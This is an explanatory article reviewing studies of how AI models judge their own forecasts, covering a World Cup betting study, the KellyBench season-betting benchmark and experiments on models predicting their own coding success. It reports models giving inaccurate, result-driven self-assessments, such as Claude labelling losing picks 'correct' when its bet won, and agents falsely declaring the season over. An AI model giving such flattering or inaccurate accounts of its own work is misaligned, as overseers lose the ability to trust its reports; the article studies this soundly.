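Ding and colleagues treat these rates as a measure of each assistant's self-knowledge and honesty in reflecting on its mistakes. By that standard, Gemini is the most honest and ChatGPT the least.

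However, an assistant needs no self-knowledge to notice that its pick was wrong when the final score is in the prompt. The assistants also nearly always made the same pick, so they were mostly describing the same mistakes. The rates must therefore largely reflect how each assistant uses the word "incorrect".

A wrong pick can fairly be called "partially correct", since a team with a true 55% chance of winning still fails to win 45% of the time. An assistant could score 100% on this measure by calling every losing pick "incorrect", without assessing the quality of its forecasts. "Partially correct" could also be an excuse, and using it for every miss would be just as uninformative.

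Claude was only slightly harsher on its worse forecasts. Its top pick was wrong in 31 of the first 94 matches, and it called 15 of those picks "incorrect". It had given the actual result an average probability of 23% in those 15 matches and 27% in the other 16.

Whether Claude had lost money made a much bigger difference to how it labelled its forecasts. It often bet on a result other than its top pick because the odds on that result seemed generous. The table shows its labels for the same 94 matches.

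| Top pick | Bet | Matches | "Correct" | "Partially correct" | "Incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Won, or no bet | 35 | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Lost | 28 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Wrong | Won | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong | No bet | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Lost | 17 | 0 | 4 | 13 |

When Claude's top pick lost but its bet won, Claude never called the forecast "incorrect" and twice called it "correct". Its 49% rate therefore depends partly on how often it bet against its top pick. An assistant that always bet on its top pick would probably have a higher rate without being any more honest.

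Claude's use of the labels also changed during the tournament. It called all of its first ten wrong picks "incorrect", but only five of the next 21. This is partly because it bet only on favourites at first. But even among wrong picks that lost a bet, the share it called "incorrect" fell from nine out of nine to four out of eight.

The calibration field is a little more informative. Claude said its probabilities had been well calibrated in 27 of the 31 matches where its top pick was wrong, which is reasonable because a single result is weak evidence of miscalibration. Two of the four exceptions were its most confident misses, goalless draws by Spain and Ecuador, which it had given 82% and 86% chances of winning. It had given its picks in the other two matches only 41% and 38%, and picks at those probabilities should be wrong more often than right.

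A better test would be to show an assistant the same forecast with different final scores. The score should change its opinion of the top pick but hardly affect its opinion of the probabilities.

### The lessons change with the result

The assistants most often reported overweighting the favourite's squad quality (40%) and attacking strength (38%). Ding and colleagues suggest that future systems should give less weight to a favourite's talent on paper when the team faces a disciplined defence, and should allow more explicitly for knockout matches that go to penalties.

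Claude's lessons were less consistent than this suggests. When a favourite failed to win, it usually wrote that it had overrated the favourite or underrated the other team's defence. But when its top pick won, it wrote about three-quarters of the time, by a rough count, that it had underestimated the winner. It did so even after Germany beat Curaçao 7–1, a win it had given a 92% chance.

England's three group matches show the pattern clearly.

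| Opponent | Claude's probability for England | Result | What Claude said it had overweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 56% | Won 4–2 | Croatia's tight defending and the risk of a draw or upset |
| Ghana | 79% | Drew 0–0 | England's attack, after the four goals against Croatia |
| Panama | 79% | Won 2–0 | The risk of a draw, after the 0–0 against Ghana |

Each explanation sounds sensible on its own, but Claude blamed the Ghana forecast on the Croatia result and the Panama forecast on the Ghana result. All three probabilities were within 2 percentage points of the market's, so there was probably little to correct.

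The forecasts as a whole don't support the lesson that Claude overrated favourites. In the first 94 matches, it gave its top pick an average probability of 60%, and 67% of its top picks were right. (This gap is smaller than its ECE of 0.116 because Claude was overconfident in some probability ranges, which narrows the average gap but adds to ECE.) The standard error is about 5 points, and some of the wins may have come in extra time, so Claude may have been well calibrated overall, but even then it would have no reason to lower its probabilities.

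Claude also did not overrate the strongest teams. It gave ten teams an 80% or higher chance of winning. Those probabilities add up to 8.5 expected wins, and eight of the teams won.

Acting on the lesson would have made Claude's forecasts worse. If it had moved 5 percentage points from its top pick to the draw in each of the 93 matches where its top pick was a team, its average Brier score would have risen by about 0.011. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's score would rise by 0.005 with this change, and most of the rest comes from Claude's top picks winning more often than it had forecast. Claude also had little to gain from raising its draw probabilities, since they implied about 22 draws in the 94 matches and there were 23.

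The researchers' advice is narrower than this, because it concerns favourites facing disciplined defences. Claude could be well calibrated on average and still overrate those favourites if it underrated others. To test this, someone would have to identify the disciplined defences before the matches, since any team that holds a favourite to 0–0 looks well organised afterwards.

Claude often bet on a draw, arguing that the weaker team defended well or that one side needed only a point. Its bets provide a rough test of that reasoning. It made 24 bets on draws that were not the market's favourite outcome, and six won. Its own probabilities implied 6.2 wins and the market's implied 5.6, so its reasons for expecting a draw don't seem to have added much information beyond what was already in the market's odds.

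### Did later forecasts change?

Ding and colleagues describe running a cycle of searching, forecasting and self-assessment for each match in the companies' ordinary chat products. It is unclear whether an assistant's earlier results and self-assessments were still in the conversation when it made its next forecast. Claude's forecasts mention earlier World Cup results, but Claude used them as news about the teams and could have found them by searching.

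Comparing Claude's probabilities with the market's gives some idea of whether Claude changed its approach, because the market's odds already reflect which teams are playing. If Claude had acted on its lessons about favourites, its probabilities for them should have fallen relative to the market's. The table shows the average differences in percentage points, along with Claude's bets.

| Stage | Matches | Favourite: Claude minus market | Draw: Claude minus market | Bets on favourite | Bets against favourite | No bet |
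|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group matches | 24 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Second group matches | 24 | −0.5 | +0.4 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Third group matches | 24 | −2.4 | +1.5 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| First 22 knockout matches | 22 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

The probabilities did not move steadily away from favourites. Nine of the first 24 matches were draws, and Claude repeatedly wrote that it should have taken a draw more seriously. In the next 24 matches, its probabilities for draws rose by only 0.4 points relative to the market's.

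A change this small may have been right. Claude had given draws an average probability of 22% in the first 24 matches. If that estimate carries as much weight as evidence from 500 past matches, nine draws in 24 should raise it by only 0.7 points. Claude's written lessons called for a much bigger change than the evidence justified, so ignoring them would have been sensible.

The larger difference in the third group matches probably arose instead because Claude expected teams that had already qualified to rest players. It gave the Netherlands 80% against Tunisia, compared with the market's 87%, and the United States 41% against Türkiye, compared with 53%. The Netherlands won and the United States lost.

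Claude's betting changed much more than its probabilities. In the first 16 matches it placed 13 bets, all on the favourite, and won four, when its probabilities implied about seven wins. In the next 78 matches it bet against the favourite 38 times and on it 15 times, and its average stake fell from $28 to $19.

This could be a reaction to losing money on favourites, but Claude's self-assessments changed at about the same time. In the first 16 matches, Claude never said it would bet differently, even after losing nine bets, but from the 17th it regularly did. A change in the software or the prompt could explain both shifts, and Ding and colleagues warn that the companies may have updated their models during the tournament. Because the switch was so sudden, such a change seems at least as likely as gradual learning.

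### Claude kept making bets it said it regretted

The four assistants' returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Staking the same amount on the favourite in every match would have earned more than any of them did. All four lost money on their bets against the favourite.

Claude did this particularly often. By the 94th match it had lost $290 of the $1,389 it had staked, with $155 lost on 38 bets against the favourite and $136 on 28 bets on the favourite. It lost $154 on the 13 bets it placed on favourites in the first 16 matches, then made a profit of $18 on the 15 later ones.

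Claude placed most of its bets against the favourite because it thought an outcome was slightly more likely than the odds implied. On average, its probability was 2.5 points higher than the market's, before allowing for the bookmaker's margin. Eight of the 38 bets won, while the market's probabilities implied 8.4 wins and Claude's implied 9.3. There were too few bets to show which probabilities were better, but the results give no sign that Claude had found outcomes the market underrated.

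After each match, Claude said whether it would now bet differently.

| Bet | Result | Number of bets | Would bet differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the favourite | Lost | 30 | 28 |
| Against the favourite | Won | 8 | 0 |
| On the favourite | Lost | 15 | 6 |
| On the favourite | Won | 13 | 0 |

After losing bets against the favourite, Claude usually wrote that its advantage over the market had been too small to justify a bet. That was also a good reason not to bet before the match, but it applies equally to the bets that won. Claude's probability averaged 2.5 points above the market's for the losing bets and 2.6 points for the winning ones.

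In the same answers, Claude often warned against judging a decision by its result. After Belgium's goalless draw with Iran, for example, it wrote that raising its stake because the bet had won would be outcome bias. Despite these warnings, its answers followed the results almost perfectly.

Claude's later bets didn't follow its own advice either. During the group stage, it wrote after 16 losing bets against the favourite that it would have bet differently, usually by not betting. It then bet against the favourite in 16 of the first 22 knockout matches and passed on only four. Twelve of those 16 bets lost, and after each loss Claude again wrote that it would have bet differently.

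If Claude could still see its earlier self-assessments, it clearly failed to act on what it had acknowledged. If it couldn't, it had no lesson to apply and was reaching the same conclusion again after each loss. Following the advice would have saved it only $4.50 over those 22 knockout matches, because the four bets that won paid almost as much as the other 12 lost.

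## KellyBench: a season of betting with results after every matchday

It was unclear whether the World Cup assistants could see the results of their earlier bets. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could. They bet through a replay of the 2023–24 Premier League season, saw the results after every matchday, and could change their method at any time. All five models lost money on average, and six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy. Some agents correctly described a fault in their strategy but kept using it, while others rewrote their programs or cut their stakes.

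### How the season works

The agents are language models that can write and run programs. Each starts with £220 and bets over 120 matchdays of about three matches each. On each matchday, the agent receives the fixtures and closing odds, runs or edits its code, and places its bets. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or on whether the match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It then gets the results and detailed player statistics, which it can use to improve its programs before the next matchday.

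The agents also have match results from 1993 onwards, odds from 2002 and player statistics from 2008, but no internet access. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, too many to fit in a model's context window, so the surrounding software summarises earlier work. An agent must place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny.

The season is probably in every model's training data. To stop agents from betting on results they remember, the instructions require them to follow a rule-based strategy instead of intuition, on threat of losing their entire bankroll. The probabilities in KellyBench therefore come from statistical programs that the agents write, not from asking a model directly about a match. The benchmark tests whether an agent notices that its program's probabilities are wrong, and how it responds.

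### How overconfidence turns a good bet into a loss

The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet that John Kelly published in 1956. As Thorp (1997), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, explains, the rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm is useful because gains and losses multiply: a bettor who loses 50% and then gains 50% is still 25% down. If a bet wins with probability $p$ and pays a profit of $r$ pounds per pound staked, the best share of the bankroll to stake is

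$$f^* = \frac{rp - (1-p)}{r}$$

At decimal odds of 2.00, $r$ is 1. A bettor who knows the true chance of winning is 55% should stake 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, or 10% of the bankroll. If the formula gives zero or less, the bettor should not bet.

Bettors have to use their own estimate of $p$, so an overconfident bettor stakes too much. In the table below, the odds are 2.00 and the true chance of winning is always 55%, but the bettor may believe it is higher. The amounts are the median result of 100 bets, starting with £100.

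| Believed chance | Full Kelly stake | Bankroll after 100 bets | Quarter of that stake | Bankroll after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | £165 | 2.5% | £124 |
| 60% | 20% | £99 | 5% | £146 |
| 65% | 30% | £20 | 7.5% | £160 |

Every bet in the table is good because it wins 55% of the time at even money. The bettor who puts the chance of winning at 65% still loses four-fifths of the bankroll by staking too much. This is why many professionals stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Doing so reduces growth somewhat when their estimates are right but protects them when the estimates are too high.

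A bookmaker's margin leaves less room for error. Bleacher Report's *The Dangers of Over Betting and Over Estimating Your Edge* gives an example in which a winning bet of £11 earns a profit of £10. Someone who believes the chance is 58% should stake 11.8% of the bankroll, but if the true chance is 55%, the right stake is 5.5%. That 3-point error makes the expected growth slightly negative.

### Growth depends on being closer to the truth than the market

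There is also a direct link between betting growth and log loss. Suppose the odds contain no margin, so the odds on outcome $x$ are $1/q(x)$, where $q$ is the market's probability. A Kelly bettor can divide the whole bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities $p(x)$ that the bettor believes. If $x$ happens, the new bankroll is $p(x)/q(x)$ times the old one. With true probabilities $p^*$, the expected growth in the logarithm of the bankroll is

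$$g = \sum_x p^*(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = D_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q) - D_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

Each $D_{KL}$ term (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the extra log loss a forecaster should expect from using the wrong probabilities. Growth is therefore the market's expected log loss minus the bettor's, so it can be positive even when the bettor's probabilities are wrong, as long as the bettor's expected log loss is lower than the market's.

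In the middle row of the table, for example, the market's probability is 50%, the bettor's is 60%, and the true probability is 55%. Their extra log losses are 0.0050 and 0.0051, which almost cancel out, so the bankroll barely changes.

The odds in KellyBench include a margin of about 5.3%. Someone who spread the whole bankroll over every match in this way would lose a further 0.052 per match, and the bankroll would grow only if they beat the market's log loss by more than that. Real bettors avoid most of this cost by not betting when the odds look about right.

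### The first matchday

The season opened with newly promoted Burnley at home to Manchester City, the champions. One run of Claude Opus 4.6 had trained a program on ten earlier seasons, and the program's estimates differed sharply from the market's.

| | Burnley win | Draw | Manchester City win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's program | 40.1% | 26.9% | 33.0% |
| Market, margin removed | 11.8% | 17.2% | 71.0% |

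At odds of 8.00, the full Kelly stake on a 40.1% chance is 31.5% of the bankroll. If the market's probabilities were right, the correct stake on Burnley was zero. Claude bet a quarter of the full Kelly stake, £17, on Burnley, along with £6 on the draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals. City won 3–0, so Claude lost all £28, nearly 13% of its bankroll.

### Every model lost money on average

Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reported the first version of the study in April, when General Reasoning, a London start-up, had tested eight systems. The current version drops three of them and includes five runs of each of the rest. The dropped systems had either struggled to finish the season or been run only three times.

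| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Log loss minus market's | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 | 12.7% |

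Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The log-loss column covers the bets the agents placed, and a positive number means their probabilities were worse than the market's. This comparison is hard on the agents because they bet where their programs disagreed with the odds, which is where a program is most likely to be wrong. Grady and colleagues also don't state whether they first removed the bookmaker's margin from the odds. Leaving it in could lower the market's three-way log loss by about 0.05, which is more than the gap between the market and either of the two best models.

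The order of those two models depends on luck. GPT-5.4's best run staked 8% of its bankroll at a time, and late in the season an £8.64 bet on Arsenal's match against Aston Villa, at odds of 10.0, returned £86.40. If that bet had lost and the run had then staked the same shares of its bankroll, it would have finished down about 28% instead of up 34%. GPT-5.4's average return would then have been about −20%, well behind Claude's.

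The average of Claude's five returns has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so its average loss is only about one standard error from zero. The gap between these two models and the bottom two is much clearer.

### What agents did after finding a fault

KellyBench distinguishes two kinds of adaptation. An agent can refit the same program to new results, or it can change its method because the old one isn't working. Agents rarely did the second. These are the clearest cases in which an agent identified a problem.

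| Agent | What it identified | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (final return −14%) | Its program gave every draw 25%, overrated home teams and misjudged promoted teams | It demanded a bigger apparent edge before betting, but left the probabilities alone |
| GLM-5 (−62%) | Luton had no Premier League matches in the data | It stopped betting on Luton but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, also newly promoted |
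| Claude Opus 4.6 (several runs) | The apparent edges on promoted teams were implausible | Nothing: it followed the program |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (about 0%) | Its program relied on home-team averages and had no edge over the closing odds | It rebuilt the program and pulled its probabilities towards the odds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (another run) | It had suffered a series of losses | It cut its stakes from 0.25 to 0.15 of the Kelly amount |
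| GPT-5.4 (first run) | Its log loss was 0.974, against the market's 0.971 | It bet pennies on 60% of matchdays |

In the first GLM-5 run, the model acknowledged its miscalibration in three documents but never corrected its program. In one, written when its bankroll was down to about £97, it noted that home wins it had predicted at 40% were happening only about 30% of the time. The bankroll recovered from a low of £93 to about £189 because the model bet more selectively, still using the same faulty probabilities.

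Summarising may have removed the diagnosis from the model's context. But the agent could have reopened the documents, and it repeated the diagnosis twice, so lost context is at best a partial explanation.

Claude had a better excuse for following its program on promoted teams. The instructions forbade betting on intuition, and overruling the program for one match might have looked like a violation. But Claude was free to add a rule to the program that moved its forecasts for promoted teams towards the market's, which would not have relied on intuition either.

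The run that lost £28 on the opening day did make such a change, switching to a program that predicted goals and blended its predictions with the bookmaker's odds. Its bankroll then rose from £135 to £219. Losing one bet on Burnley is hardly any evidence against a forecast of 40%. The forecast itself was much better evidence that something was wrong, and Claude could have questioned it before kick-off.

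GPT-5.4 was also sensible to drop to penny bets. Its program's log loss was only 0.003 worse than the market's, but a bettor has to beat the market to overcome the bookmaker's margin. The agent gave up any chance of a large profit, but that chance was worth little without an edge.

### Did adapting help?

Runs that fully adapted lost 11.1% on average, those that partly adapted lost 49.6%, and those that never adapted lost 70.0%. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to adapting, because GPT-5.4 and Claude did most of the adapting and were also better in other ways. Runs that went bankrupt also had less time to adapt.

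Comparisons between runs of the same model give mixed evidence on whether making changes during the season helps. The only Gemini run that refitted its program gained 34%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But Claude's most profitable run never changed anything during the season. It had also tested its program on its training matches, which produced an absurd backtest return of 9,858%. Its small stakes and some luck probably explain its profit better than its forecasts do.

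Reacting to results can also do harm. One GPT-5.4 run tracked the returns of four betting rules and kept switching to whichever had the best record. The run lost 33%, the worst result for GPT-5.4. At odds of about 3.0, luck alone typically moves the return on 30 equal bets by 26% of the amount staked, so the rule with the best record was often just the luckiest.

For the same reason, an agent can't learn much about its edge from its bankroll. A bettor with no skill loses about 5p per pound staked, but at odds of 3.0 it would take about 3,200 bets for that loss to reach twice its standard error, and a season has only 380 matches. Comparing the program's log loss with the market's is far more informative, and the agents could do this before placing a bet because they had odds for about 8,000 earlier matches.

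Grady and colleagues write that most runs never refitted their programs, but by their own count only seven of 25 failed to do so. Many more, 22 of 25, failed to deal with promoted teams.

Several runs had trouble carrying out their plans. Seven wrote code for Kelly stakes and never used it, and eight declared the season over while it was still going. One Kimi run did so 39 times. Another Kimi run sent a garbled command that put £251, or 98% of its bankroll, on Burnley against Luton, and it went bankrupt. These failures cost a great deal of money, but they are not evidence about whether a model can learn from its forecasting errors, because a model that treats the season as over, for example, has no reason to revise its probabilities.

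### Home wins, draws and outsiders

The agents' programs mostly erred by overrating outsiders. Claude's 40% for Burnley is one example. A Kimi run bet on Sheffield United, the bottom team, because its program used the club's win rate over 30 years and found an apparent edge of 233%. A GLM-5 run reached £464 by winning a few long shots, then kept backing outsiders and fell to £155. By the researchers' count, 22 of the 25 runs had miscalibrated probabilities for draws or outsiders.

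A program with poor discrimination would make this mistake even if it were perfectly calibrated. Suppose it gives every home team a 45% chance of winning, and home teams do win 45% of the time. Whenever a weak team hosts a strong one, a bet on the weak team will look like a huge bargain by the program's estimate. The program will lose money on these bets because the market's odds better reflect the difference between the teams.

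That season had 82 draws, compared with a historical average of 97. GLM-5's fixed 25% draw probability implied about 13 more draws than occurred. That gap is only 1.5 standard deviations, and 25% was close to the long-run average. GLM-5's main mistake was using the same probability for every match, when the market gave Burnley against City only a 17% chance of a draw.

The evidence of a bias towards home teams is weaker. GLM-5 found that home teams given a 40% chance of winning won about 30% of the time, but it isn't clear whether this covered all matches or just its bets. If it covered only bets, even an unbiased program should show a shortfall, because the agent picks the home teams whose chances the program has overestimated. Claude's problem was giving too much weight to home-team averages and too little to the teams themselves. Neither case shows that language models overrate home teams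 when they state probabilities directly.

### The expert rubric and attempts to help Claude

Because one season's profit is noisy, Grady and colleagues also scored the agents' methods. They consulted people who had worked at quantitative betting funds and drew up 45 criteria worth 52 points in total. For example, an agent gets one point for full Kelly stakes or two for fractional ones. It also gets one point for treating promoted teams specially and one for accounting for false discoveries from testing many ideas on the same data.

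Claude had the highest average rubric score, 26.5%, or about 14 points. Runs with 11 to 18 points went bankrupt about 8% of the time, and those with 5 or fewer about 55% of the time. Part of this link exists because the rubric itself rewards cautious staking. A high score also means that an agent works the way professionals do, not that its probabilities are accurate.

The researchers tried to help Claude in three ways, with three runs each. They first gave it a research report and more than 30 papers on football forecasting and betting. Claude read the report but didn't read all of the papers thoroughly. Its rubric score stayed at 29.5%, the same as in three runs without the papers, and it ended the season with a lower average bankroll.

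Next they kept the papers and replaced the surrounding software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This didn't raise the average bankroll above the original level either. Finally, they gave Claude the rubric itself, and Claude's score rose to 55.0% and its average return to −0.7%.

The changes in return don't mean much with so few runs. Claude's returns vary so widely that the difference between a three-run and a five-run average has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The jump in the rubric score is more informative because it shows that Claude could use many of the experts' methods when given a list of them. A lack of coding ability therefore does not fully explain its low score without the list.

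### Was the test too hard?

The bookmaker's margin alone could account for a loss as large as GPT-5.4's, so the loss is not evidence that it chose bets worse than chance would. An agent with no skill that staked 4% of its bankroll on each of 115 bets would lose about 21% on average. GPT-5.4 averaged 115 bets per run, often with larger stakes, and lost 8%.

The market was also hard to beat, so it may have been unreasonable to expect a profit. Premier League odds are among the most accurate, and closing odds can reflect line-ups and late injuries that the agents never saw.

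The agents didn't need to beat the market to avoid large losses. An agent that found no edge could have bet a penny on each of the 120 matchdays and lost at most £1.20, about half a percent of its bankroll. Compulsory betting therefore doesn't explain the size of the losses. Most agents staked far more because they relied on their programs' estimates of edges that didn't exist. The losses of the three weaker models are hard to explain without this kind of overconfidence, although some came from broken commands. Bad luck could reasonably explain the losses of GPT-5.4 and Claude.

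The task asked agents to maximise growth, which a bettor with no edge does by staking as little as possible. Agents may have misunderstood this and seen penny bets as giving up.

Prior knowledge of the season should have made the test easier. In its reasoning, GPT-5.4 recalled the score of Burnley against City but then wrote that it had to rely on its model. Grady and colleagues found no sign of agents using remembered results, and the heavy losses make widespread cheating unlikely. The ban on intuition probably affected the results more than memory did, because it also kept the agents from using ordinary football knowledge. The World Cup assistants, which could state their own probabilities and look up the odds, came much closer to the market than the agents' programs did.

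El Cronista's *Los modelos de IA pierden hasta la camisa* repeated the researchers' conclusion that AI consistently did worse than humans, but that conclusion is based on only two people, who each had a week to build a model.

| Forecaster | Return | Bets | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in football models | +5.1% | 39 | 73.1% |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | 140 | not reported |
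| GPT-5.4 (average of five runs) | −7.9% | 115 | 22.3% |
| Dixon–Coles, a statistical model from 1997 | −15.4% | 249 | not reported |

The specialist's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those 39 bets, so the profit proves little. The method is more impressive, because the specialist designed about 260 features, tested them with corrections for chance findings, and kept fewer than ten. Dixon–Coles beat three of the five language models, not all five as stated in one passage of the paper.

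More runs would help only up to a point, because every run bets on the same 380 matches. Repeating the test over several seasons would be better, but a single GPT-5.4 run costs about $2,000. Nobody appears to have published KellyBench results for newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which forecast the World Cup. Grady and colleagues plan a live version once models start to do well, and models could not have memorized those results.

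## Coding contracts, quizzes and conjectures: models that predict their own success

The agents in *KellyBench* took their probabilities from programs they had written. Other researchers have asked models directly how likely they are to succeed at a task, and in one experiment the models also saw the results of their earlier attempts. Models usually overestimated their chances. After failing some tasks, several models turned down more work and earned more money, but they became little better at recognising which tasks they could do.

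### Nine contracts in a row

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. For each contract, the model stated its chance of writing correct code in a single attempt, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, gaining $1 if the code passed every test and losing $1 if it failed any. The model could see the earlier contracts, its code for them, the results and its total profit.

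The contracts came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. The researchers picked 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model worked through 512 (2⁹) sequences of nine contracts, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Across these sequences, exactly half of the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, and earlier results didn't help predict the next one. The researchers built the sequences before GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so they replaced any task that didn't fit for these two models.

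A model would earn nothing on average by either accepting or declining every contract. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

The researchers turned reasoning off. Otherwise, the model could have solved the task in its reasoning before estimating its chance of success, and the estimate would not have been a forecast.

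At the ninth contract, every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's stated chances and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated chances somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. General ability doesn't fully explain which models improved, because Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

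### How profits rose without better discrimination

A model's average profit per contract offered is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks it accepts and the share of unsolvable tasks it accepts. The model can therefore earn more just by becoming more selective. The table shows this for a hypothetical model with an AUROC of 0.70, whose estimates for solvable and unsolvable tasks follow bell curves of equal width.

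| Contracts accepted | Solvable tasks accepted | Unsolvable tasks accepted | Success rate on accepted tasks | Profit per contract offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 cents |
| 90% | 96% | 84% | 53% | 6 cents |
| 70% | 82% | 58% | 59% | 12 cents |
| 50% | 64% | 36% | 64% | 14 cents |

The model ranks the tasks the same way in every row. It earns more than twice as much at 50% acceptance as at 90% because most of the extra contracts it declines are ones it would have failed. Barkan and colleagues found that the real models' gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. Between the first and ninth contracts, AUROC rose only slightly for most models and fell for several smaller ones.

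The models had little information for predicting which tasks they would fail. By the ninth contract they had seen at most eight results, on unrelated tasks. A model whose code failed learned only that it had failed at least one test, not which test or why, and a model that declined a contract got no result. From this, a model could learn that it was failing more often than it expected, but it could hardly learn that it was bad at a particular kind of task, such as handling dates. Some of the tasks that every model failed may also have had unclear instructions or faulty tests, which would be hard to spot in advance.

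Feedback didn't improve discrimination on the memory task in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* either. Models' confidence in right and wrong answers barely differed on a six-point scale. It was 0.06 points higher for right answers without feedback and 0.06 points lower for them with it.

### Why decisions moved more than stated probabilities

Nearly all of the models' decisions fit the rule of accepting a contract if its stated chance of success reaches some threshold. When most estimates are close to the threshold, a small fall in confidence can change many decisions. Suppose a model accepts contracts at 80% or above. If its estimates for ten contracts are 95, 90, 90, 85, 85, 85, 80, 80, 75 and 75, it accepts eight. If every estimate falls by 10 points, the average drops from 84% to 74%, and the model accepts only three.

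Someone who wants to maximise expected profit should accept any of these contracts with a chance above 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. At its threshold $p_T$, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so if $u(w)$ is the value it places on a total profit of $w$ dollars,

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

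If a model with no profit so far has a threshold of 75%, setting $u(0)$ to 0 and $u(1)$ to 1 gives $u(-1) = -3$. Losing a dollar therefore lowers its utility three times as much as gaining one raises it. By this method, all the models were risk-averse at every level of profit, though most were less risk-averse once they had lost more than $2.

The high thresholds have at least two other possible explanations. Models had instructions to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could raise the threshold of even a risk-neutral model. A model might also act as if its stated chances were too high. If tasks it rates at 75% succeed only half the time, declining everything below 75% maximises profit.

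The researchers take the close fit to a threshold as evidence that the stated chances guide the decisions. However, each model wrote its chance and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have just kept the two consistent. A close fit is also easy to get when a model accepts nearly every contract. If it accepts 95% of them, a threshold of zero predicts 95% of its decisions correctly.

### How much should eight results change a forecast?

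A model can learn from its results and still put its chance of success above 50% at the ninth contract. Suppose it first estimates that chance at 80%, then sees four successes and four failures. If the first estimate counts as much as 10 past cases, the formula for updating on a record of results gives (8 + 4)/18, or 67%. If it counts as much as 50 cases, the formula gives 76%. Only a model that gave its first estimate no weight would fall to 50%.

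Selective models also had better records than Barkan and colleagues' account suggests. The researchers write that models stayed overconfident despite failing half the time, but only a model that accepts every contract would fail that often. The imaginary model in the table succeeds on 64% of the contracts it accepts when it accepts only half of those offered, so its record would give it less reason to lower its estimates.

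GPT-4.1's lack of change is harder to defend. It would be reasonable only if the model's first estimate deserved as much weight as hundreds of past cases, but that estimate was far too high.

The Sonnet models' estimates may have fallen partly because the models became more cautious in general. The instructions said that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that the model should be more careful in future. The model had these instructions from the first contract, so they can't fully explain a change over time. But after every contract, another message told the model to reflect on its successes and failures, and these repeated reminders could have made it more cautious whatever the results.

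The experiment's data could help show whether models learn from their results or just grow more cautious. Every pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks occurs once, so one could compare a model's ninth estimate after mostly successes with its estimate after mostly failures. A model that learns should be more confident after the successes, while one that is just growing cautious should give about the same estimate in both cases. The published results average over all 512 sequences, so they don't show which happened.

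### Forecasts before a single task

In a simpler experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models for one forecast on each of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, without giving them a record of earlier results. They warned the models in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated how many tasks it would solve.

Most models were better than chance at telling tasks they could solve from tasks they could not. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the GPT and Llama models, so less overconfident models were not always better at identifying the hard tasks.

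*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) likewise found that models' overall confidence was a poor guide to their overall performance. Before models attempted questions in law, mathematics, science and other subjects, the study asked whether they could answer them. Models that were more confident than others on one set of questions tended to be more confident on the other sets too, so much of the difference in confidence between models may reflect a general tendency rather than knowledge of what each can do.

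### Forecasts during long software tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models judge their chances of success better once they have started work. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a real fault in a software project. An agent could use up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a piece of code, and estimated its chance of success after each one. The researchers told the agents that they would be evaluated on the accuracy of their estimates, not on whether they fixed the fault.

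All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although it was the weakest model in the test. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first but later fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it kept rising slowly on the other tasks, which narrowed the difference.

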